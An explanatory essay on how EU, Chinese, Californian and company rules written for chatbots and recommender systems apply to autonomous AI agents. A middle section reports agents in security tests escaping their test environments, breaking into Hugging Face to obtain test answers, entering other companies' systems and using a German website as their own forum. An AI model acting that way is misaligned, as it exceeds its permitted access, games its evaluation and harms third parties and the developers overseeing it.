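# Do rules written for recommender systems and chatbots still cover autonomous AI agents?

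## What the rules assumed, and what agents do differently

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions in other systems, such as logging in to accounts, sending messages, buying things or changing records. Legislators and companies wrote many of their AI rules before agents came into wide use, and they mostly had two older kinds of software in mind, recommender systems and chatbots. A recommender system ranks or suggests items, such as posts or products, for a person to choose from. A chatbot answers a person in conversation and leaves any action to that person. Both stop after producing an output, such as a list, a text or a score. An agent also takes actions, meaning steps that change something outside the agent, such as payments or deletions.

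Regulators have so far tended to apply their existing rules to agents. In a discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) agreed that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". The European Commission takes a similar view of the EU AI Act in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, though it calls its thinking preliminary. Both positions are about whether the law applies. A rule can apply to an agent and still have little effect, and its effect is harder to judge.

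### One request, three systems

Suppose someone types "find me a cheaper broadband contract".

On a comparison site, a recommender system ranks offers. The person opens two or three, reads the terms of one and enters their bank details. A skewed ranking can do harm because people tend to choose from near the top. But if the person leaves the site without signing up, the household's existing contract doesn't change.

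A chatbot returns a page of advice. It may search the web for current prices first, but that does not make it an agent, since the DRCF paper treats looking things up as something ordinary assistants also do. The chatbot might name a provider and say that the person's current contract has no exit fee. If it is wrong about the fee, the person has time to find out by reading the contract or ringing the company.

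An agent with access to the person's email, broadband account and payment card can switch them to a new provider. It finds the end date of the current contract, compares offers, picks one, fills in the order form, accepts the terms, pays, and gives notice to the old company if necessary. The person receives a confirmation. If the agent misread the exit fee, the household still has to pay the actual amount. The British regulators describe similar household agents that turn an instruction such as "sort my bills" into a series of steps and carry them out. The regulators also warn that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes the process hard for the user to follow.

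The boundary between these systems is less clear than the example suggests. The DRCF sets out five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment. An "assistant" plans a few steps and proposes the next move, but the user carries it out. An "operator" completes a bounded task once the user has authorised it, as the broadband agent does. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting but needs human approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels.

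Changing a product's settings can move it from one level to another. If the broadband agent must get the person's consent through an approval prompt before it pays, the person decides on the payment but not on the dozen smaller steps that led up to it. The regulators count a service as an agent if it takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, even if it is built on a recommender system.

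### What the early rules were for

California legislated first, against fake accounts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in effect since July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The law forbids using a bot to communicate or interact with people in California while misleading them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so prompt a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law. Although the definition mentions "actions", the law targets deceptive conversations. It was not written to address harms such as an agent buying its own user the wrong broadband contract. A proposal to amend the law, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August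 2025.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, apply to algorithms that companies use "to provide information to users", according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The authorities were worried about what people see and how much of it, so companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or use them to manipulate lists of trending topics. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is at work, explain its basic principles, and let them turn off either the personalisation or the recommendations altogether.

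That off switch is a good remedy for a news feed because it changes the next page the user loads, but switching off an agent after it has signed a broadband contract leaves the contract in place.

The EU's Digital Services Act, also of 2022, takes a similar approach to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. The legislators' reasons, given in *DSA Recital 70* in the Act's preamble, were that ranking affects what people can find and helps some messages spread. The Act accordingly defines a recommender system narrowly, as a system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its online interface (*Article 3*, in the copy kept by the compliance firm Prighter). Platforms must explain the main parameters of the ranking in their terms and conditions and, where they offer several ranking options, let users change between them at any time (*Article 27*, Prighter).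 Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling (*Article 38*, Prighter). According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have had to meet their duties since August 2023, and all others except micro and small enterprises since February 2024.

The EU AI Act of 2024 reaches much further. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, in categories such as recruitment and credit scoring. Its definition of an AI system includes "decisions" among the possible outputs, so it was written with more than lists and texts in mind. Recital 12 defines autonomy as some independence from human involvement.

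The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, still assumes a person reading an output. It asks providers of high-risk systems to help overseers avoid relying too heavily on what the system produces, particularly where it offers "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". For remote biometric identification, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in fields such as policing and border control. The article also calls for a stop button or similar control, which is more useful for a system that takes actions than for one that gives advice.

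### Three assumptions

Three assumptions run through these laws, although none of the laws holds to all of them throughout.

The drafters assumed that a system produces an output, such as a list or a text, which a company can label, explain or reorder and an inspector can examine afterwards. After an agent makes a switch, the household has a new contract, a smaller bank balance and perhaps a router that no longer works. The agent's choice of contract can be called an output, since it is a decision, and that may be enough to bring the agent within a definition. But a duty to explain or label that output covers much less of what the system does than it would for a list or a text.

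They also assumed that a person stands between the output and its effect, and I-know-better paternalism could therefore give way to information.

If legislators expect a person to read a list of recommendations before acting on it, they don't need to ban bad lists. They can require that the person be told how the ranking works, or that the speaker is a bot, and leave the choice to them. This assumption matters more than the other two because when an agent acts before anyone reads its output, the explanation reaches nobody, or reaches someone only after the money has been spent.

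Finally, the rules assumed that the person affected is the user. The Digital Services Act requires disclosure to the "recipient of the service", the Chinese provisions protect mainly the user, and California law protects the person talking to the bot. But an agent's mistakes often affect people who don't use it. If the broadband agent ends the old service a week too early, a flatmate who works from home and has never heard of the agent loses a week's connection. The AI Act departs furthest from this assumption. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening articles, shows that its scope extends to "affected persons" in the Union. Many of the Act's high-risk categories concern people, such as job applicants, who never operate the system.

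### Older rules for machines that act

Financial regulators have long dealt with machines that act. EU law on securities markets defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention. Nobody reads each order before it reaches the exchange. Instead, the law requires the trading firm to have risk controls, trading limits and safeguards against erroneous orders.

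Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. The legislators clearly foresaw that a decision might be made without human involvement and might affect someone other than the system's user.

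Even the platform laws contain rules of this sort. Platforms use software to remove posts and suspend accounts, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must disclose any use of automated means in the decision and explain how to contest it. It is due no later than the date of the restriction, so the software may act before the user receives it. China's provisions focus on information, but one article requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and it also covers the algorithms that allocate jobs.

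These precedents are useful but narrow. In each, one firm's software performs a known type of act, such as a trade or a suspension, in a setting that the firm or its regulator understands well. The broadband agent deals with an inbox, a comparison site, two telecoms companies and a bank, for someone who runs none of them.

### Who is involved

The AI Act defines two of the roles around an agent in *Article 3* (European Commission copy). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. These definitions do not cover two other roles that matter a great deal once a system acts. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A third party is any person or business, other than the principal, that the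 agent deals with or affects.

In the broadband case, the householder is the principal and the company that markets the agent is the provider. The two telecoms companies and the flatmate are third parties. The householder is not a deployer, because the use is personal. The Act's duties for deployers therefore apply to no one, unless the company that runs the agent as a service also counts as a deployer.

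The roles are arranged differently when an employer connects an agent to its recruitment inbox and tells it to find ten people to interview. The agent screens the applications, ranks them, and sends rejections to everyone below tenth place. The employer is both principal and deployer, the software company is the provider, and the applicants are third parties. An applicant in eleventh place has the most to lose from a bad ranking but sees only the rejection.

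### Four questions to ask of a rule

Whether a rule written for chatbots or recommender systems still works for an agent depends on four questions:

1. Do the words of the rule reach the act?
2. Who bears the duty?
3. Can that person or organisation perform it?
4. Does performing it still serve the purpose of the rule?

An employer might write a simple rule for chatbots, such as "review AI text before you use it". The rule works well when an employee asks a chatbot to draft a letter. The letter is AI text, and sending it is use. The employee is responsible for the review and can read the draft before sending it, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes.

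The wording covers only part of what the recruitment agent does. A rejection email is AI text, but a rank in a database is hardly text, and neither is closing an applicant's file. It is also unclear who "you" refers to. The recruiter who gave the instruction did not send the emails, and the manager who bought the software may never have opened it. Somebody could perform the duty if the agent held each email for approval, but with several hundred applicants the employer would lose much of the time it hoped to save. If the agent sends the emails as it goes, nobody can review them beforehand.

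Suppose the employer does make the agent wait, and a recruiter reads every rejection email. The emails are polite, correctly spelled and addressed to the right people. But the rule exists to stop mistakes before they hurt someone, and the mistake most likely to hurt an applicant is in the ranking, which the recruiter has not looked at.

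## Whether an agent falls within the law, and from when

To fall under the EU AI Act, an agent must meet the definition of an AI system, which is easy. The strictest duties apply only if the provider also intends the agent for one of the uses listed in the Act and has put it on the market or into service. Those two conditions suit a product with one job and a release date, but many agents have no single job, and in 2026 models got into the systems of outside companies while still being tested.

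### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, hold that an agent satisfies every element of this definition, and the broadband agent does.

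The agent is machine-based. It has autonomy because the householder types one sentence and the agent chooses the steps. It would still be autonomous enough if it stopped for approval before every payment, since the Act requires only some independence from human involvement. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act's wording is "may exhibit", though an agent that changes its plan when an order form rejects a postcode is slightly adaptive. The agent also has an explicit objective, which is to get a cheaper contract.

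Inference separates AI from ordinary software. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote to automate operations. A standing order that pays the broadband bill every month moves money but infers nothing, so the Act does not cover it. The agent, however, has to infer from emails and price lists which contract to cancel and which form to fill in.

That leaves the outputs. The Act's list of examples does not mention actions, but it is open-ended and includes decisions, which an agent's actions carry out. Nannini and colleagues rely instead on the words about influencing an environment, which they think capture exactly what distinguishes agents from models that only produce text. That goes a little too far, because the words cover agents without distinguishing them from other systems. A chatbot's advice also influences an environment once somebody follows it,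 and the definition covers chatbots too.

The European Commission takes the preliminary view that the Act covers agents, but does not treat them as a separate category. Because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different things, the Commission describes only what is typical. It says an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many products. The agent as a whole is usually an AI system because it has some form of interface. Two sets of rules can therefore apply to one agent, one for the company that made the model and another for the company that built the agent on top of it.

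The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not bind courts. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, it is hard to see how a court could read the definition to exclude the broadband agent.

### High-risk status depends on purpose

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Alternatively, its provider may intend it for a use in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material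 and technical documentation.

The recruitment agent falls within the law because Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems that screen applications and evaluate candidates. Nannini and colleagues stress that how the provider describes the technology makes no difference.

The broadband agent is not high-risk. Annex III's entry for essential private services covers tasks such as judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. If the new broadband company runs a credit check on the householder, the company's scoring system may be high-risk, but the agent that filled in the form is not. The agent's provider must still meet some transparency duties and obey the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to agents.

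This classification depends on the area of use, not on the software's power to act. Software that ranks CVs for a recruiter is high-risk even if it never sends an email, while an agent with access to a family's inbox and payment card is not. The legislators' focus on use was sensible, since a wrong rejection can leave someone without a job and a wrong broadband contract costs perhaps a few hundred pounds. But some of the damage an agent can do depends on its access. An agent that deletes ten years of email while looking for an old invoice does the same harm whatever its official purpose.

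Now suppose the owner of a garden centre subscribes to a general-purpose agent and asks it to sort forty applications for a sales job. The provider advertises the agent for "email, documents and admin". The agent does the same work as the recruitment agent, but its provider never mentioned recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues say the law is unsettled on whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing the purpose this way, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the system.

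Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 lean towards the stricter view. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same material shows that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. On that reading, a system whose stated purpose is "email, documents and admin" is probably high-risk. Nannini and colleagues consider it safer for the provider either to exclude areas such as employment by both contract and technical means, or to build the product to the most demanding standard that foreseeable uses would require.

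If the provider does exclude recruitment properly, its duties would fall on the garden centre, because Article 25 makes anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk the provider of that system. A 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help the new one with technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. If the exclusion is clear, one sentence typed by the owner would therefore give the garden centre the duties of a software manufacturer, with no right to help. The law's wording covers the act and identifies who bears the duties, but the garden centre has no realistic way to perform them.

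None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Article 111 also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. An employer can therefore use the recruitment agent throughout 2027 without following the Act's high-risk rules, but data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions, already applies.

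### Small tasks that add up

Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the Annex III areas from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and fits one of four descriptions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Examples in the Act's preamble include sorting documents into categories, spotting duplicates, indexing and translation. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market.

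Much of a recruitment agent's work seems procedural, such as copying qualifications from CVs into a table, removing duplicates, translating a cover letter from Polish and setting aside applications without the required driving licence. But the last task can exclude an applicant before any assessment begins if the agent fails to recognise a foreign licence.

A provider cannot exempt one agent by dividing its work into steps, because the exemption in Article 6(3) depends on the task the provider intends the system to perform. Under the same article, a system in an Annex III area is also always high-risk if it profiles people. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling on any ordinary reading, so the recruitment agent remains high-risk.

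The exemption is harder to police when an employer combines several products. One might extract data from CVs and another translate cover letters, while a general-purpose agent reads the results and decides whom to invite. The first two providers can argue that their products only prepare an assessment, and the agent's provider may have excluded recruitment in its terms. The applicants face the same ranking as before, but the employer may be the only one who knows that the products form a recruitment system. An agent that can call on other agents may assemble such a chain while it works, long after each provider documented its reasoning. A chain like this lacks the clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risk profile and settled division of roles that Gardhouse and colleagues argue the Act tacitly assumes.

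### An agent that changes after its assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For recruitment systems, the provider does the check itself. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

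The idea comes from product safety law, and it works well for a lift because the manufacturer knows when somebody has fitted a new motor. A recruitment agent can change in less obvious ways. The company that supplies the underlying model may update it, or the employer may connect the agent to a background-check service. Those changes can still be dated and traced to whoever made them. But an agent that keeps notes on which candidates the managers liked might, over six months, come to favour people who resemble those candidates. It would then no longer be the agent that the provider assessed, even though nobody had modified it.

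Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. The Act partly addresses it. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Providers therefore have a reason to describe the expected changes broadly. If a provider documents only that the agent "adapts to the employer's preferences", that arguably covers the six months of drift, and an applicant can then learn very little from the assessment about how the agent behaves.

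Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This does not rule out every agent that learns, since a provider could log how the agent's choices change or wipe its notes each month. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An inventory would show that someone had added the background-check service, but it would be less useful for detecting the slow change in preferences, because the agent would go on sending the same kinds of email through the same systems.

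An agent can behave differently in a new setting even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first attempt lost money, but a later version with better models and tools did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A vending machine isn't a high-risk system and one shop is not much evidence, but a test in Anthropic's offices would have poorly predicted how the system behaved at the *Journal*.

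To know whether a change affects compliance, the provider also needs a way to measure compliance, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's notion of accuracy suits many of the tasks people give to agents. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance by weighing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct, so there is no obvious score that could fall after a change.

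Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is of little help with agents, because connecting an agent to a bank account takes no training and changes what it can do far more than most retraining would.

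### Models that got out during testing

All of this assumes that somebody has released the agent. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from that detail.

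A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model had treated the companies as part of the exercise.

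Independent researchers found that in May OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI said that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that the company could not confirm the rest of the researchers' findings. In another incident, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum for themselves.

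### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the AI Act to Soares as "product legislation". Its duties start when a provider places an AI system or model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of commercial activity. An AI system can also come under the Act when someone puts it into service, including when a provider does so for its own use. A general-purpose model comes under the Act only when it is placed on the market.

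Article 2(8) reinforces this by excluding research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models in research or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, calls that clause fatal in the present cases.

The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check conformity. OpenAI had planned no such test, even though a model inside Hugging Face's servers had arguably reached real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues more broadly in the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental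 agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

The argument that the exclusion stops applying when the model escapes is persuasive, because the exclusion exists to protect research and breaking into a stranger's servers is not research. But losing the exclusion is not enough for the Act to apply. The model must also have been on the EU market, or the system in service there.

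The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Its 2025 guidelines partly support this. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a provider also places a model on the market by using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that has an unreleased model write the code for its commercial products comes close to this kind of use, but one that is only examining the model does not, unless the break-in itself counts as an effect on people's rights.

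*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company, and gives arguments on both sides. One exclusion, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that serve "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". But companies use unreleased models for many purposes, including legal work and personnel matters as well as research on the next model. A model that also answers questions from the personnel department would seem to fall outside the exclusion. Andrš warns companies not to assume that in-house systems are out of scope.

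The Act also applies to non-European providers if people use their system's output in the Union, so the agent's visit to the German-language website might provide another link to the EU. But the Commission's transparency guidelines advise that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself trigger the transparency duties of a foreign provider whose system is not on the EU market. If the same reasoning holds elsewhere in the Act, an agent that happens to reach a European website during an American test does not bring its developer under the law.

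The Commission's main answer concerns the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the Commission designates it. Providers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, describes the duties in detail. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code calls for providers to test a model as part of an agent with tools, over whole sequences of actions.

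So if a company eventually sells the model, its months of testing can come under the Act. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties attach only once a model is on the market. Both can be true of a model that the company later releases. For a model that is never released, the guidance sets out when the lifecycle begins, but nothing in the law clearly triggers the duties. Oddly, if a model escapes halfway through testing, whether its developer had duties that day may depend on a commercial decision that nobody has made yet. The company could even shelve the model afterwards and argue that it never had any duties.

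The Hugging Face case may be easier because it involved two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for that model regardless of the other model's status.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle the matter soon. Lagodinsky told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty", and thinks the Act needs an update if the testing exemption really is that broad.

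### Which incidents companies must report

Providers of systemic-risk models must tell the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, about serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information and possible corrective measures. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that it had sent no formal report about RubyGems.

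Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German website. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, but in the same month The Next Web carried a Commission statement that it had. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI reported it late.

OpenAI's choices are weak evidence of what the law requires, because a cautious company may report more than it must. Lawyers disagree about even the clearest case, the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters thinks, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that it probably fell outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release.

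It is also unclear whether incidents involving agents are severe enough to count as serious under the Act. Its definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm notes that industry has criticised these terms as vague. The break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly meet the definition, and the German website incident fits it less well still. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the website or did measurable harm. Yet a regulator would want to hear about a set of agents using a stranger's website to exchange messages, because it is an early warning.

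American state laws have the same weakness. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena find that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the incident happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They conclude that the Hugging Face break-in arguably did not qualify. Deciding whether an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe requires the information that a report would supply, so they propose a lower threshold and more visibility into unreleased models. California is ahead of the EU in one respect, because its law, as Pistillo notes, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic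 risks from internal use of their models.

### What the AI Office can do about it

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, by which time the Hugging Face break-in had already happened. The Commission can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission may evaluate models before release.

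The AI Office began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases at all.

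They also disagree about what the Office could do if it does. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market, and that "the height" of its powers is imposing fines. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can get access to models, run its own evaluations, require companies to reduce risks and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models.

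Article 93 allows the Commission to *request* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Scannell is right that the Office cannot itself switch off a model, but Benifei is also right that a company with a large European business would find such a request hard to ignore. However, Benifei was speaking of models "placed on the EU market", and an unreleased model has no customers to recall it from. Gori sees no consensus on whether the Office can use its powers on a model still in testing.

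Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a more practical objection with Soares: a provider can announce that it has shut down a model and carry on with a different one. Pandit would rather have regulators clarify which safety measures they can demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

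## Acceptable-use policies: when the user did not do it

An AI developer's usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, applies to its customers from the first login, whether or not an agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The policy lists what customers may not do with a product, from designing weapons to posting fake reviews, and most entries complete the sentence "do not use our product to ...". That wording suits cases where the user wants the forbidden result, but an agent may do something forbidden when a householder has only asked it for a cheaper broadband contract.

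### A contract with the user

A usage policy binds people because they agree to it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require users to follow the company's usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products. That includes people who type into the Claude app, companies that build products on Claude, and the customers of those companies. If the recruitment agent runs on Claude, the software company and the employer are both users.

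Developers enforce their policies mainly through users' accounts. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn a suspected offender or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. According to Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies people of confirmed violations and may restrict their access to its AI products or their Google account if they repeat them. OpenAI may delete the account. Both Google and OpenAI let people appeal. None of these measures provides a remedy for the person harmed, such as an applicant whom the recruitment agent wrongly rejected.

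Closing an account makes most sense when the user knew what they were doing, because it takes the tool away from a spammer and may deter others. A few rules mention intent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating someone without disclosure "in order to deceive", and Anthropic forbids users to "intentionally bypass" its safeguards. Most rules don't mention it, and under English and US contract law, a person can usually breach a term without meaning to. This rarely mattered with chatbots, because the request was good evidence of intent. Someone who asks for a phishing email and then sends it can hardly claim they didn't mean to. An agent, however, can break a rule while carrying out an innocent request.

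Developers sometimes act against people who may not have known the rules. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third party tools* describes how Google cut people off for using outside agent software such as OpenClaw. Google wanted to shut off access quickly, but acknowledged that some users might not have known they were violating its terms and suggested it would let compliant users regain access. Those users had at least chosen the software, whereas a user whose agent takes an unexpected step may not have chosen anything that broke a rule.

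### From "decisions" to "actions"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October of that year, barred "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas included employment, housing, insurance and migration. The wording fits software that turns down a tenant better than it fits an agent that fills in and submits someone's visa application, because an official makes the visa decision. But a mistake by the agent, such as a wrong date on the form, could still lead the official to refuse the visa.

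OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, replaced "decisions" with "actions". These include "transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services, or other important interests. The visa form is a submission. The list of areas now begins with "such as", so it is no longer exhaustive.

In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), OpenAI calls this a clarification of its requirements for high-stakes uses. That is partly fair, since OpenAI had already told users of an earlier agent, in *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. But a customer who read only the October 2025 policy could reasonably have concluded that submitting forms was allowed.

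The new clause is so broad that it might cover even the broadband agent. A contract costing £30 a month is probably not high-stakes. But if the agent ends the old service a week early, the flatmate who works from home loses what many people would call an essential service. OpenAI does not define "essential service" or specify who must do the human review, how carefully, or whether looking at the agent's summary afterwards is enough.

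OpenAI's consumer terms suit chatbots better than agents. They divide everything into "input" and "output" and require users to evaluate output before using or sharing it. Users can't do that when an agent turns its output straight into a payment. The terms also forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on them, such as an employment decision, with no exception for human review. So an American shop owner who sorts job applications on a personal account seems to break the terms even after reading every application, although the usage policies would allow it.

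Anthropic's wording has changed more. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) required a qualified professional to review certain advice and decisions "prior to dissemination or finalization". The phrase suggests a document that one person drafts and another checks before it is sent out. That policy mentioned agents only in its disclosure rules, alongside customer-facing chatbots, and had no clause about what agents do. In 2025 Anthropic added examples of forbidden agent uses. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, the 2025 version also limited the requirements for high-risk uses to consumer-facing outputs, so it was doubtful whether they covered an employer's internal ranking of applicants.

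The current version, effective from 12 November 2026, removes that doubt. It lists screening, ranking and rejecting job candidates among its high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified person with authority to change the AI's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to implement a decision. In the recruitment case, the recommendation is the ranking, so a recruiter who checks only the tone of the rejection emails has not complied. This requirement is a clear improvement on a rule such as "review AI text before you use it".

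An exemption covers "carrying out a decision a person has already made". If a manager picks ten applicants and tells the agent to reject the rest, the rejections need no further review. If the manager decides only to hold ten interviews, the agent is choosing who gets them, and the exemption doesn't apply. A similar exemption covers fixed rules, as long as the model exercises no judgement about the individual. "Reject anyone without a driving licence" stops being a fixed rule once the agent has to judge whether a foreign licence is valid.

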